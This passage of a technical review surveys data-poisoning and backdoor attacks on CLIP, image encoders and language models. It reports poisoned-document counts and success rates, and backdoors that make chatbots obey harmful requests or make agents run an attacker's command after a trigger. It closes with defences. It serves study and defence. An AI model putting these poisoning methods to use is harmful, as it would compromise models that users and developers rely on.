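For the backdoor, they added a trigger to many different pictures and gave them captions about the target class. With about 300 poisoned pictures in Conceptual Captions, or 0.01% of the dataset, the attack succeeded about 50% of the time in zero-shot classification. They trained 32 models at each of three poisoning rates, which took nearly 10,000 GPU hours. None of the poisoned models had significantly lower accuracy on clean pictures.

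The 40% is for one picture chosen before training, while the 50% is for any picture with the trigger, so the two aren't comparable. The backdoor also took a hundred times as many pairs.

Carlini and Terzis stress that earlier backdoor attacks on supervised learning needed to poison about 1% of the training data. But that figure comes from attacks that leave every label correct, whereas their own attack uses false captions. Some of the difference may therefore come from the false captions rather than from how CLIP learns.

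### Does a larger dataset dilute the poison?

Training 32 models for every setting was too expensive for further tests, so Carlini and Terzis switched to a measure that varies less between models. It takes the difference $S' - S$ that Dai and colleagues later used as a watermark, which is the extra similarity among pictures with the trigger, and divides it by a measure of spread:

$$z = \frac{S' - S}{\sigma}$$

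Here $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the similarities between ordinary pictures. The formula in the paper divides by the variance, but the reported values fit the standard deviation. In one poisoned model, ordinary pictures had a similarity of about 0.1 and triggered ones had 0.78, which gives a score of about 5.

With 300 poisoned pictures, the score stayed almost constant as the dataset grew from 50,000 pairs to 3 million, even though the poisoning rate fell from 0.6% to 0.01%. With 75 poisoned pictures, it stayed steady up to a million pairs and then declined. The number of poisoned pictures therefore seems to matter more than their share of the data, at least above some minimum. If this continued at larger scales, an attacker would need to poison fewer than 40,000 (0.01%) of CLIP's 400 million pairs.

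The score is limited as evidence because it measures whether triggered pictures resemble each other, not whether they resemble the target class. Carlini and Terzis show that two pictures with similar embeddings are much more likely to be classified the same way, but that class may not be the one the attacker wants. In the watermark experiments, some triggers clearly made the pictures' embeddings more similar, yet hardly any of the pictures were classified as the target class.

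Larger models also got higher scores. A model with 1 million parameters never acquired the backdoor, models with 5 million scored from 0.3 to 5.4, and models with 30 million scored from 5.1 to 5.9. All these tests used a model or dataset smaller than the original, since scaling up would have cost too much.

### Two encoders, one false pair

Carlini and Terzis point out a difficulty in poisoning captions that doesn't arise with labels. A supervised classifier can fit a false label only by changing how it treats the picture, because the label is fixed, but a model trained on captions can also change the false caption's embedding.

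Suppose the attacker pairs a picture of a dog with a caption about basketball, and the two embeddings start at right angles. Training can lower the loss by moving the picture's embedding towards the caption's, the caption's towards the picture's, or both towards each other. If only the caption's embedding moves, the picture's stays near those of other dogs and the model still classifies the picture correctly. An attacker who wants to corrupt the image encoder therefore needs training to move the picture's embedding.

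For this reason, the 2021 attack paired the picture with a variety of captions. Training could in principle move the embeddings of all the captions, but moving the picture's embedding is simpler. In the backdoor version, the pictures also vary, but all contain the trigger. An attacker who doesn't mind which of the two encoders goes wrong doesn't have this difficulty.

Xiang, Yang and Jiang (2026), in *Beyond Native Success*, reproduced the 2021 attack, then combined encoders from the poisoned model with encoders from a clean one to test where in the model the backdoor ends up. The table gives the share of triggered CIFAR-10 pictures that each combination put in the target class.

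| Image encoder | Text encoder | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | Clean | 9.9% |
| Poisoned | Clean | 99.99% |
| Clean | Poisoned | 9.9% |
| Poisoned | Poisoned | 100% |

The backdoor is entirely in the image encoder, as Carlini and Terzis intended. The poisoned text encoder has no effect, since 9.9% is about chance for ten classes. But Xiang and colleagues started from OpenAI's trained weights, so the experiment doesn't show how the backdoor would be split between the two encoders if both learned from poisoned data from the start.

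### Zero-shot and downstream classifiers

In the targeted attacks, Carlini and Terzis found that a downstream classifier was vulnerable exactly when the zero-shot classifier was. In the backdoor attack, however, a zero-shot classifier could be vulnerable when a downstream classifier on the same encoder was not. They had no explanation for this difference and left the question to future work.

The two classifiers rely on different comparisons. Poisoned training brings triggered pictures closer to captions about the target class, and a zero-shot classifier compares pictures with text of that kind. A downstream classifier learns where clean pictures of the class lie. A triggered picture could move close to descriptions of geese without moving close to pictures of geese. But the same could happen to the chosen picture in a targeted attack, so this can't be the whole reason for the difference.

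The mismatch doesn't always occur. When Xiang and colleagues reproduced the attack, it succeeded almost every time with both kinds of classifier, but only 0.01% of the time in image–text retrieval, which ranks items by how well pictures and text match. They attribute the low rate to retrieval bypassing the part of the model that carries the backdoor, but that explanation seems incomplete because retrieval still uses the image encoder. Bringing a particular item to the top of a long list may also be harder than changing a choice among ten classes.

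An attack's success rate in one use of a CLIP model is therefore poor evidence of its success rate in another use. A user who tests only a downstream classifier could miss a backdoor that works in zero-shot classification.

### Is a caption a label?

Researchers disagree about whether CLIP should be grouped with image-only encoders. Huang, Erfani and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Backdoor Samples in Contrastive Language Image Pretraining*, call it self-supervised because nobody annotates the data by hand. Carlini and Terzis present their attacks as a warning about self-supervised learning in general. Dai and colleagues call CLIP a landmark of contrastive learning, but they exclude the 2021 attack from their re-evaluation. They argue that poisoning a caption is like manipulating a label, and therefore easier than poisoning images alone.

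CLIP fits the usual definition of self-supervised learning, since captions come with the data. But the difference that matters to the attacker is that CLIP's loss can refer to the target class through a caption, while the image-only loss cannot. Suppose a batch contains captions about a goose, a laptop and a truck, and a picture of a goose has similarities of 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1 to them. With a temperature of 0.1, the picture's loss is 0.07 if it is paired with the goose caption and 4.07 if it is paired with the truck caption. Training can reduce the higher loss by making the picture more similar to the truck caption.

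A caption still gives the attacker less control over an image's embedding than a label would, because training may move the caption's embedding instead. As with image-only encoders, the attacker also does not control the downstream classifier.

Not every attacker can write captions. Someone who buys an expired domain can change a picture but usually not its caption, because the dataset's list contains the caption's text but only a link to the picture. They can still create a false pair by putting a new picture under a caption that already names the target. Someone who posts new pages before the data is collected can supply both the picture and the caption.

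Huang and colleagues also tested an attack that left the captions unchanged, which is closer to the image-only attack of Saha and colleagues. They added the trigger only to pictures whose captions already contained the target, "banana". With ResNet-50 as the image encoder, this succeeded on 95% of triggered pictures at a poisoning rate of 0.07%. The attack worked better with new captions, succeeding on 100% of triggered pictures at a poisoning rate of 0.01%.

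The table compares these results with those of Saha and colleagues for MoCo v2, which learns from pictures alone. Huang and colleagues could download only 2.3 million of the pairs in Conceptual Captions. The numbers of poisoned pictures are calculated from the poisoning rates.

| Study | Captions | Poisoned pictures | Poisoning rate | Classes | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carlini and Terzis | Attacker's choice | 300 | 0.01% | 1,000 | About 50% |
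| Huang and colleagues | Attacker's choice | About 230 | 0.01% | 1,000 | 100% |
| Huang and colleagues | Unchanged | About 1,600 | 0.07% | 1,000 | 95% |
| Saha and colleagues, ImageNet-100 | None | About 650 | 0.5% | 100 | 9.3% |
| Saha and colleagues, full ImageNet | None | About 1,300 | 0.1% | 1,000 | 2.0% |

The poisoning rates exaggerate the advantage of captions. The 2021 backdoor used a rate 50 times lower than the main experiments of Saha and colleagues, but nearly half as many poisoned pictures, because its dataset was much larger. It is more informative to compare the experiment with unchanged captions to the one on the full ImageNet dataset, because they used similar numbers of poisoned pictures. The success rate was 95% with unchanged captions and 2% on ImageNet. In both experiments, the trigger appeared only on examples of the target class and was the only false thing in the data.

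This suggests that captions help the attacker considerably even when somebody else wrote them. From a true caption about a banana, the model can learn to associate the trigger with a fixed subject, much as it can from a correct label. But the experiments also differ in their triggers, target classes and training programs, and later image-only attacks do far better than the simple patch. None of these studies measured the effect of captions directly by training the same image encoder on the same poisoned pictures with and without them.

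The two success rates for false captions, 50% and 100%, also come from tests that used different kinds of captions. Carlini and Terzis used only captions from the training data for their backdoor, to avoid assuming that the attacker knew which descriptions the zero-shot classifier would use. Huang and colleagues used captions that followed the same templates as those descriptions, which probably made the test easier for the attacker. They also report results for only one target class.

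### More data and other encoders

Some high success rates for CLIP come from stronger attackers, as in two 2024 attacks that are both named BadCLIP. *Pre-training CLIP against Data Poisoning with Optimal Transport-based Matching and Alignment* (2025) says they modify the training process, and Dai and colleagues class them as encoder-controlled.

Huang and colleagues assumed that the attacker controls only the data, and repeated their attacks on two more datasets, Conceptual 12M and RedCaps, which comes from Reddit. The table gives attack success rates in percent with ResNet-50.

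| Attack | Poisoning rate | Conceptual Captions | Conceptual 12M | RedCaps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patch, new captions | 0.01% | 100 | 100 | 96.9 |
| Patch, captions unchanged | 0.07% | 95.0 | 91.5 | 94.9 |
| Targeted poisoning, no trigger | 0.01% | 100 | 100 | 100 |

The attacks work about equally well on all three datasets. Four other kinds of trigger, at a rate of 0.1%, were less predictable, with success rates from 36% to 99%. The models were weak by current standards. Their zero-shot accuracy on clean ImageNet pictures was about 17% for Conceptual Captions and mostly between 20% and 30% for the other two, so these results are limited evidence about how the attacks would work on a highly accurate encoder.

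Attack success depended heavily on the design of the image encoder. Huang and colleagues trained a vision transformer, which processes a picture as a sequence of small squares, on Conceptual Captions. With unchanged captions and the same poisoning rate, attack success was 19%, compared with 95% for ResNet-50. With new captions, the patch attack reached 99.8%, but at ten times the poisoning rate used for ResNet-50. The finding that larger models are easier to backdoor may therefore hold only within one design.

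They also found what they believe is a backdoor that nobody planted. Conceptual Captions contains 798 similar pictures of birthday cakes with the same caption, about 0.03% of the pairs they had. They searched for a pattern that would make their own model associate other pictures with that caption, and found a cake-like one that worked on 92% of ImageNet test pictures. A similar search on a public model trained on Conceptual 12M found a pattern that worked on 99%. As a control, they searched for patterns that would make the models associate pictures with great white sharks, and these worked only 45% and 13% of the time, respectively.

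The repeated cakes are a plausible cause, but the test isn't conclusive. The search for the cake pattern began from a picture of a cake, while the shark searches began from random values. Such a search can also find an adversarial example, which works without a backdoor. Retraining the model without the 798 pictures and testing the same pattern would give stronger evidence.

In all these experiments, the researchers added poisoned pairs to datasets that had already been cleaned. A real attacker's pairs would have to survive that cleaning, and false captions make this harder because a program can check whether a picture and its caption match. Li, Xiao and colleagues (2026) found in *TraceGuard* that a standard similarity filter removed 97% of the poisoned pairs in the 2021 backdoor attack and all of those in the targeted attack, along with about 5% of clean pairs. For three later attacks on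 image–text training, it removed only between 1% and 26% of the poisoned pairs.

### Triggers in the text

Carlini and Terzis say they could also attack the text encoder, but report results only for images. Yao, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *ToxicTextCLIP*, put the trigger in the captions instead. Their attacker wants any search containing a certain word or sentence to return pictures of boats, whatever else the user asks for. They trained models from scratch on a million pairs each from Conceptual Captions and YFCC.

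The table shows the percentage of searches in which a picture of the target class came first. Without an attack, it was 0.4%.

| Training data | Trigger | Simple baseline | ToxicTextCLIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conceptual Captions | Word | 72.1 | 92.7 |
| Conceptual Captions | Sentence | 64.4 | 98.7 |
| YFCC | Word | 50.5 | 70.6 |
| YFCC | Sentence | 67.0 | 79.1 |

Yao and colleagues attribute the lower figures on YFCC to its noisier captions, which make any association harder to learn, including a false one. The YFCC models were also much less accurate without an attack, at 11% compared with 33%, so the noise may have protected them only by making them worse overall. Adding more poisoned pairs largely made up for the noise. On Conceptual Captions, 50 to 75 pairs put the target among the top five results more than 80% of the time, and on YFCC it took about 75 to 250 pairs to achieve similar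 success.

In tests of targeted poisoning without a trigger, the attack succeeded with 23 of 24 pictures on Conceptual Captions and 22 of 24 on YFCC, compared with 15 and 16 for an earlier method.

Xiang and colleagues could not reproduce the text trigger's success. Even after trying a range of settings, they got the target into the top five only 21.5% of the time on Conceptual Captions, whereas Yao and colleagues report about 99%. In their retrieval tests, adding the trigger to a query made the target less likely to come first. Swapping clean and poisoned encoders had no visible effect, so neither encoder seemed to carry a backdoor.

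The results may conflict because the models had different prior training. Xiang and colleagues again began with OpenAI's trained model, which had already learned what ordinary captions mean from 400 million pairs, while Yao and colleagues trained new models on data that included the poisoned captions from the start. But the 2021 image attack succeeded almost perfectly on the same OpenAI model, so prior training doesn't block every attack. Training a new model on the same poisoned captions, then swapping its encoders for clean ones, would show whether the trigger works through the text encoder.

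## Can a language model's pre-training be backdoored through its text?

A language model learns from text alone. Pre-training splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and trains the model to predict each token from the ones before it. For a passage of $T$ tokens, the loss is

$$L = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p(x_t \mid x_1, \dots, x_{t-1})$$

where $x_t$ is the token at position $t$ and $p$ is the probability that the model gives it. This is self-supervised learning, because the text itself supplies the right answer at every position.

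An attacker can write the target output into a language model's pre-training text, much as Gu and colleagues used false labels. Suppose a poisoned document contains a trigger followed by the text that the attacker wants the model to produce. The loss then includes a term for that text given the trigger, and training lowers this term by making the text more probable after the trigger. Contrastive learning on images alone doesn't give the attacker this option, because the target class does not appear in the loss. This comparison is an inference from the loss functions, not an experimental finding.

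The attacker regains only part of the lost influence, because most people never use a model straight from pre-training. Developers first turn it into a chatbot or an agent through post-training, which usually begins with supervised fine-tuning. In this stage, the model learns from prompts paired with chosen answers. An attacker who can only place text on the web has no access to it, just as an attacker who poisons an image encoder has no access to the downstream classifier.

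In *Winter Soldier*, Bouaziz, Usunier and colleagues (2025) taught language models secret responses that appeared nowhere in the training data. They used an optimisation procedure to construct the poisoned text, which made up less than 0.005% of the tokens. They wanted dataset owners to be able to prove that someone had trained on their data, as with the image watermarks of Dai and colleagues.

### Moving the meaning of a word

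Researchers had poisoned unlabelled text before large language models became common. Earlier language software often relied on word embeddings, which place related words close together. GloVe, a popular method, learns them from how often words occur near each other. It gives each word $u$ a word vector $w_u$ and a context vector $c_u$, and adjusts them until, for any two words $u$ and $v$,

$$w_u \cdot c_v + b_u + b'_v \approx \log C_{uv}$$

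Here $C_{uv}$ counts how often the two words occur close together, and $b_u$ and $b'_v$ are numbers GloVe also learns for each word. Adding text to the training corpus changes these counts. If a pair has a count of 10 and new text adds 90, the logarithm of the count rises from 2.3 to 4.6. If the count was already 10,000, the same addition raises the logarithm by less than 0.01. The effect depends mainly on how often the pair already occurs, and much less on the size of the corpus.

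Schuster et al. (2020) used this relationship in *Humpty Dumpty* to move words closer to, or further from, other words of their choice. The attacker needed only a small sample of the victim's corpus and didn't have to know which embedding method the victim used. Among programs built on the altered embeddings, a résumé search engine ranked a chosen résumé first, a program that finds names in text missed certain companies, and a translation program confused an invented word with an English word of the attacker's choice.

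Schuster and colleagues describe this as the first data poisoning attack on transfer learning, where one model's training feeds into another's. It isn't a backdoor attack, because the attacker doesn't add a trigger to the inputs at test time. The invented word comes closest to a trigger, since the attack affects only text that contains it.

### The experiment with 250 documents

Early work on poisoning language models assumed that an attacker controls a fixed share of the training data. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested whether the number of poisoned documents matters more than their share of the data.

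The researchers trained models from scratch with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network). They used about 20 tokens of text per parameter, a common rule for making the best use of a computing budget, and also trained the two smaller sizes on half and double that amount. For each of these eight combinations of model size and data amount, they put 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random positions in the training data. They ran each setup three times, for a total of 72 models.

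Souly and colleagues used a harmless backdoor, meant to make the model produce gibberish after the trigger and write normally otherwise. They chose this behaviour because they could measure it during pre-training. A backdoor that makes a model obey harmful requests can be measured only once the model has learned to refuse them.

They measured success by perplexity, which is $e^{L/T}$, with $L$ and $T$ as in the loss above. If every token in a passage has a probability of 1%, its perplexity is 100. They had each model continue 300 test passages with and without the trigger, and compared the perplexity of the continuations. An increase of more than 50 with the trigger meant a noticeable loss of quality. With 250 or 500 poisoned documents, the increase was above 200 at the end of training for every model size. With 100 documents, the attack failed.

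The share of poisoned data follows from simple arithmetic. If $N$ poisoned documents contain $k$ tokens each on average, and the dataset has $D$ tokens, the share is

$$\frac{Nk}{D}$$

The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them contained 420,000 tokens. The table shows how their share of the data shrinks as the dataset grows, and how many documents an attacker would need to keep that share at 0.1%.

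| Model size (parameters) | Training tokens | Share from 250 documents | Documents for a 0.1% share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 million, half the usual data | 6 billion | 0.0070% | 3,600 |
| 600 million | 12 billion | 0.0035% | 7,100 |
| 2 billion | 40 billion | 0.0011% | 23,800 |
| 7 billion | 140 billion | 0.0003% | 83,300 |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | 0.00016% | 154,800 |

The largest model was trained on about 22 times as much text as the 600-million-parameter model was when given its usual amount. If success depended on the poisoned share of the training text, an attack that needed 250 documents on the smaller model would need about 5,400 on the larger one. Souly and colleagues suggest that larger models compensate for the dilution because they learn more from each example. Carlini and Terzis had seen a similar pattern in image models trained with captions.

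The number 250 isn't a general threshold, though. In a second set of experiments, Souly and colleagues continued training Pythia, an existing model with 6.9 billion parameters, to make it switch from English to German after a trigger. They started from three points in its original training, after 35,000, 71,000 and 142,000 batches. In each case the model learned the switch after four batches of only poisoned samples. The amount of earlier clean training made little difference, which supports the main result. But four batches contain about 4,100 samples, far more than 250. The model needed more poisoned samples when they were packed densely into batches, possibly because it then had fewer training steps in which to learn from them.

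### Other evidence on count and share

*Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026) mainly studies whether public comments could carry poison into web datasets, but it also reports experiments on models trained on poisoned text. The poison favours one company over a competitor and uses no trigger, so it doesn't create a backdoor. The researchers trained models with 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters on about 40 tokens per parameter, and measured how much more often each model preferred the favoured company than a clean model did.

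They kept the poisoning rate fixed across model sizes, so the larger models were trained on more poisoned text. Multiplying the rate by the size of each dataset gives the number of poisoned tokens, which allows comparisons between models trained on similar amounts of poisoned text at very different rates. The table shows the increase in preference, in percentage points, before any post-training.

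| Poisoned tokens | Smaller model | Larger model, at a tenth of the rate |
|---|---|---|
| About 0.3 million | 65 million parameters: 9.5 | 709 million parameters: 11.1 |
| 0.5–0.6 million | 150 million parameters: 16.0 | 1.3 billion parameters: 11.2 |
| 2.6–2.8 million | 65 million parameters: 18.6 | 709 million parameters: 17.6 |
| 5–6 million | 150 million parameters: 20.1 | 1.3 billion parameters: 18.7 |

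In three of the four rows, the two models differ by less than two points, although one had ten times the poisoning rate of the other. Graf and colleagues don't make this comparison, and the effect is close to its maximum in the last two rows. Still, the results suggest that, with another kind of poisoning and much smaller models, the number of poisoned examples also matters more than their share of the training data.

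The share does matter for damage to the model as a whole. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, measured how much poison raises a model's perplexity on clean text. They found that the relative increase $\Delta$ roughly follows a power law,

$$\Delta \approx C\varepsilon^{a}$$

where $\varepsilon$ is the poisoning rate and $C$ and $a$ depend on the model and on how long it has trained. They prove that $a$ would normally be 2 if the training objective changed smoothly with the poisoning rate around a well-defined optimum. In that case, diluting the same poison in ten times as much text would reduce the damage a hundredfold. Their own models gave values of $a$ that weren't whole numbers, which they attribute to rare but influential examples in the data.

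These results are consistent with the experiment with 250 documents, because a backdoor isn't meant to affect clean text. A plausible reason for the difference is that ordinary documents counteract the poison's effect on ordinary text, but almost none of them contain a rare trigger, so they don't train the model to respond to it differently. Similarly, adding a few sentences to GloVe's training data has a large effect on a pair of words that rarely occur together.

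### Fine-tuning brings back chosen answers

In supervised fine-tuning, the chosen answer serves as the label. An attacker who can write the examples therefore has the same advantage as one who can falsify labels, and can show the model the trigger in the kind of conversation it will have after release. But the attacker needs access to the fine-tuning data, which developers usually check more carefully than web text.

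Souly and colleagues repeated their test at this stage with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open chatbot from Meta. They used poisoned examples to make it comply with harmful requests whenever the trigger was present. The number of poisoned examples again mattered far more than their share. They fitted a formula to the results,

$$A = 0.86\, n^{-0.86^{b}}$$

where $A$ is the attack success rate as a fraction, $n$ the size of the dataset and $b$ the number of poisoned examples. By this formula, a success rate of 80% takes about 30 poisoned examples in a dataset of 1,000 and about 34 in a dataset of 100,000. With a constant share, 30 would have become 3,000. The requirement does grow, but extremely slowly, hence "near-constant" in the title. Souly and colleagues warn that other formulas could fit the same data.

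The number of poisoned examples needed also depends on the training settings. In experiments that fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo to switch languages, the attack needed 20 to 90 poisoned examples to reach 80% success, depending on the learning rate, which controls how far each training step changes the model.

Clean data can even strengthen a backdoor. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned an open 8-billion-parameter model on 5,000 poisoned examples meant to make it answer in German after a trigger. The examples were lists of numbers, with no German words, generated by a copy of the model that had been instructed to answer in German. Training on these examples alone had no effect. When the researchers added 100,000 similar lists without the trigger, generated by a copy without those instructions, the model answered triggered prompts in German 72% of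 the time.

The same thing happened with a small image classifier poisoned with 500 digits that had a patch and a false label. Adding 9,000 correctly labelled digits without the patch raised the attack's success rate on other kinds of digit from 9.8% to 60.5%.

Clarke and colleagues explain this with a simple regression. Suppose a model estimates how strongly the task (such as continuing a list of numbers) and the trigger each lead to the behaviour, and call these effects $w$ and $v$. In the poisoned examples, the task and the trigger always occur together, so the data shows only that

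$$w + v = 1$$

The model can satisfy this by linking the behaviour to the task, but then the trigger does nothing when a user asks about something else. Clean examples of the same task, without the trigger or the behaviour, add the equation $w = 0$, so the whole effect has to come from the trigger.

This finding complicates the idea that clean data only dilutes poison. However, the clean examples had to resemble the poisoned ones, since unrelated examples weakened the effect, and the attack still needed a minimum number of poisoned examples. All the experiments used fine-tuning or a small classifier, so they don't show whether the same happens in pre-training, where most of the text is unrelated to the poison.

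### Does a backdoor survive post-training?

Souly and colleagues measured their main results straight after pre-training. They separately fine-tuned Pythia models that had the language-switching backdoor, using 2,000 examples in which the user wrote in German and the model answered in English. The attack success rate fell almost to zero. However, this training directly opposed the backdoor's behaviour, and a developer who doesn't know about the backdoor might not train against it. Souly and colleagues therefore leave open whether such backdoors would survive realistic post-training.

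In *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024) trained models of five sizes, from 604 million to 7 billion parameters, on 100 billion tokens each, and poisoned 0.1% of the data. They then applied clean supervised fine-tuning, followed by direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers. They called an attack persistent if it still had a measurable effect afterwards.

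| Intended effect | Trigger | Persistent at 0.1%? |
|---|---|---|
| Producing gibberish | Yes | Yes, on up to 100% of prompts |
| Repeating the private contents of a prompt | Yes | Yes, and more strongly in larger models |
| Complying with harmful requests | Yes | No |
| Favouring a product or a false fact | No | Yes |

The third attack changed the models' behaviour, but after the trigger they often produced incoherent text instead of harmful answers. Zhang, Rando and colleagues suggest that their models may not have been capable enough to learn the more complex pattern.

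The gibberish attack also persisted at a poisoning rate of 0.001%, or one million tokens, only about 2.4 times the 420,000 in the 250-document experiment. But every model trained on the same amount of text, so these results can't show whether the attack depends on the number of poisoned tokens or on their share of the training data.

Post-training can also remove backdoors that an attacker plants in fine-tuning data. In *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026), poisoning 2% of the examples that teach a model to refuse harmful requests produced an attack success rate above 90%. A later round of DPO on clean data deactivated the backdoor.

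Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, studied a more complex backdoor over a longer training process. They pre-trained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens each, with 0.1% of the data poisoned. They then used clean post-training to turn the models into agents that operate a computer by typing commands. This post-training combined supervised fine-tuning, DPO, and reinforcement learning that rewarded correctly completed tasks. The backdoor was meant to make the agent issue a command of the attacker's choice.

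The table gives success rates in percent after all three stages, averaged over three runs, for the more successful of two kinds of poisoned document. One trigger was ordinary text that could occur in a user's request, and the other was a rare string. Hu and colleagues let the agent try each prompt 32 times and counted a success if any attempt included the command. The table also gives the rate for single attempts.

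| Model size | Ordinary trigger, any of 32 | Ordinary trigger, single attempt | Rare trigger, any of 32 | Rare trigger, single attempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 13.1 | 0.7 | 2.1 | 0.1 |
| 1.7 billion | 51.9 | 10.9 | 4.0 | 0.4 |
| 4 billion | 92.7 | 50.9 | 10.5 | 1.8 |

Clean models never issued the command. Post-training didn't remove the backdoor. The attack's success rate was low right after pre-training, before the models had learned the format of a conversation, then rose during supervised fine-tuning and mostly held steady after that.

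Success also increased with model size, whereas Graf and colleagues found that larger models kept less of the poison's effect. At a poisoning rate of 0.1%, supervised fine-tuning reduced the shift in preference from 18.6 to 7.4 points in their smallest model, and from 19.0 to 2.6 points in their largest. Their poison planted a preference between two companies, which affects answers to ordinary questions, so fine-tuning on ordinary conversations may weaken it. Hu and colleagues planted a backdoor, and fine-tuning has nothing to correct if the backdoor never activates during that training. The model sizes also barely overlap, since the largest model Graf and colleagues tested falls between the two smallest that Hu and colleagues tested.

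### From gibberish to complex behaviour

Some accounts of the 250-document result go beyond the evidence. In *Fortune*, Nolan (2025) reported that a few hundred documents could poison "even the biggest AI models", although the largest model in the experiment had 13 billion parameters. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) objects that leading models are much larger, and that making a model write gibberish is far simpler than making it steal data. Souly and colleagues themselves say that more complex behaviour may require more poisoned data.

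Hu and colleagues tested this most directly. In some additional runs, they fixed the number of poisoned documents and trained larger models on more text. The table shows the percentage of prompts for which at least one of 32 attempts succeeded, using the rare trigger after all post-training.

| Poisoned documents | 0.6 billion parameters, 15 billion tokens | 1.7 billion parameters, 40 billion tokens | 4 billion parameters, 100 billion tokens |
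|---|---|---|---|
| 250 | 0 | 0 | Not tested |
| 2,500 | 0.1 | Not tested | 1.4 |
| 50,000 | 0.6 | 20.8 | 0.8 |

With the ordinary trigger, 250 documents also had no effect at any of the three sizes. The same number had reliably produced gibberish after pre-training, but this experiment tested for a working command after post-training. Either the different behaviour or the later measurement could explain the failure.

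The last row doesn't settle whether the number of poisoned documents or their share of the training data matters for this kind of backdoor. If only the number mattered, the three rates should be similar, and if only the share mattered, they should fall from left to right. Neither pattern appears, but each rate comes from a single run, and repeated runs can differ greatly. In the main experiment, three runs of the 1.7-billion-parameter model with the rare trigger gave rates from 0.3% to 9.4%. The 20.8% is higher than all of these, even though that model was trained with a quarter of the poisoning rate and about a tenth as many poisoned documents.

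## How well do defences work?

Many tools can find backdoors in models trained on labelled data, but most of them work badly on encoders trained without labels. They rely on a gap between poisoned and clean pictures, and that gap is much smaller in attacks such as CTRL. Defences built for encoders do better, at least in their designers' own tests. Some add only a little training time, while others need a large set of pictures that the defender knows are clean.

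### Why tools built for supervised models fail

In a supervised attack, poisoned pictures can form their own cluster, whereas an attack on an encoder has to entangle them with the target class. *On the Difficulty of Defending Contrastive Learning against Backdoor Attacks* (Li, Pang and colleagues, 2023) compared supervised and contrastive attacks that used the same types of trigger. In the supervised networks, the loss on poisoned pictures fell much faster than on clean ones, because a fixed trigger is easier to learn than the varied appearance of an object. In the contrastive encoders, the two losses fell at about the same pace, and the poisoned pictures overlapped heavily with the target class.

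Anti-Backdoor Learning, a supervised defence, sets aside the pictures whose loss falls fastest early in training, then makes the model unlearn them. Li and colleagues ran it on CIFAR-10 with 500 of the 50,000 pictures poisoned. When it set aside 500 pictures, it caught 464 of the poisoned ones in a supervised attack but only 12 in CTRL. When it set aside 5,000, it caught 56% of CTRL's poisoned pictures. Random choice would have caught 10%, so the loss helps somewhat in finding poisoned pictures, but the defence also set aside about 4,700 clean ones.

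Another supervised tool, SCAn, looks for a class whose embeddings seem to come from two groups instead of one, and flags the odd group. In the original CTRL paper, Li and colleagues tested it on 5,000 triggered and 5,000 clean CIFAR-10 inputs, with a false alarm rate of 0.5%.

| Attack | Triggered inputs caught | Triggered inputs missed | Clean inputs flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| CTRL, self-supervised | 1,400 (28%) | 3,600 | 25 |
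| CTRL's trigger, supervised | 3,150 (63%) | 1,850 | 25 |
| Patch, supervised | 4,850 (97%) | 150 | 25 |

The gap between 28% and 97% is only partly due to the missing labels, because the triggers also differ. About half the gap remains when both attacks use CTRL's faint trigger. Accepting more false alarms didn't help against CTRL, since SCAn still caught 1,400 inputs when it flagged 100 clean ones.

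The follow-up study reports the same figures for CTRL's trigger, but 51.5% instead of 97% for the supervised patch. The reason for the difference is unclear. The study also tested a patch attack on a contrastive encoder. SCAn caught 28.4% of those inputs at a false alarm rate of 0.5%, and 76.7% at a rate of 2%, compared with 85.5% for the supervised patch. So a supervised tool can work fairly well on an encoder if the trigger is a visible patch and the defender tolerates more false alarms.

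Testing equal numbers of triggered and clean inputs also makes any detector look more useful than it would be in practice. If one input in 1,000 carried CTRL's trigger, SCAn at the 0.5% setting would raise about 18 false alarms for every triggered input it caught.

Other defences designed for supervised learning did no better in the follow-up. Fine-pruning removes the neurons that clean pictures activate least. Removing about 240 neurons stopped the supervised attack, but in the contrastive encoders attack success and clean accuracy fell together, and stopping the attack meant removing nearly every neuron. STRIP mixes an input with other pictures and treats a prediction that doesn't change as a sign of a trigger. At a false alarm rate of 1%, it caught 1.1% of CTRL's inputs, about what random flagging would catch. Activation clustering needs labels, and even when Li and colleagues supplied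 them, it failed to pick out the target class.

For each class, Neural Cleanse searches for the smallest pattern that makes the model assign pictures to that class. It reports a backdoor if one class needs a much smaller pattern than the others, giving an anomaly score above 2. The supervised patch attack scored 4.57, the contrastive patch attack 1.09 and CTRL 0.72. Li and colleagues count the supervised results as successes for the defence, but the supervised attack with CTRL's trigger scored 1.47, which is below the threshold. Part of the difficulty therefore comes from CTRL's faint trigger and would also exist in training with labels.

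### Before training: finding the poisoned pictures

Hashes can't reveal poison that was in a dataset from the start, so a defender has to search the data for it. PatchSearch, by Tejankar and colleagues, does this without labels or clean data. It relies on poisoned pictures lying close together in the embedding space because of the patch they share. The steps are:

1. Train an encoder on the suspect data and sort the embeddings into 1,000 clusters with k-means.
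2. Take a picture and find the small square that contributes most to its being in its cluster.
3. Paste that square onto 1,000 other pictures that lie near the centres of their own clusters. The number that switch to the first picture's cluster is its poison score.
4. Score two random pictures from every cluster, drop the quarter of the clusters with the lowest scores, and repeat until no clusters are left.
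5. Use the 20 highest-scoring squares to train a classifier that recognises the trigger, run it on the whole dataset, and remove every picture it flags.
6. Train a new encoder on the remaining data.

A trigger that the encoder has learned will move many pictures into a new cluster, while a square of goose feathers will move few. Dropping clusters reduces the number of pictures to score to about 8,000 out of 127,000, with 2,000 in the first round, 1,500 in the next, and so on.

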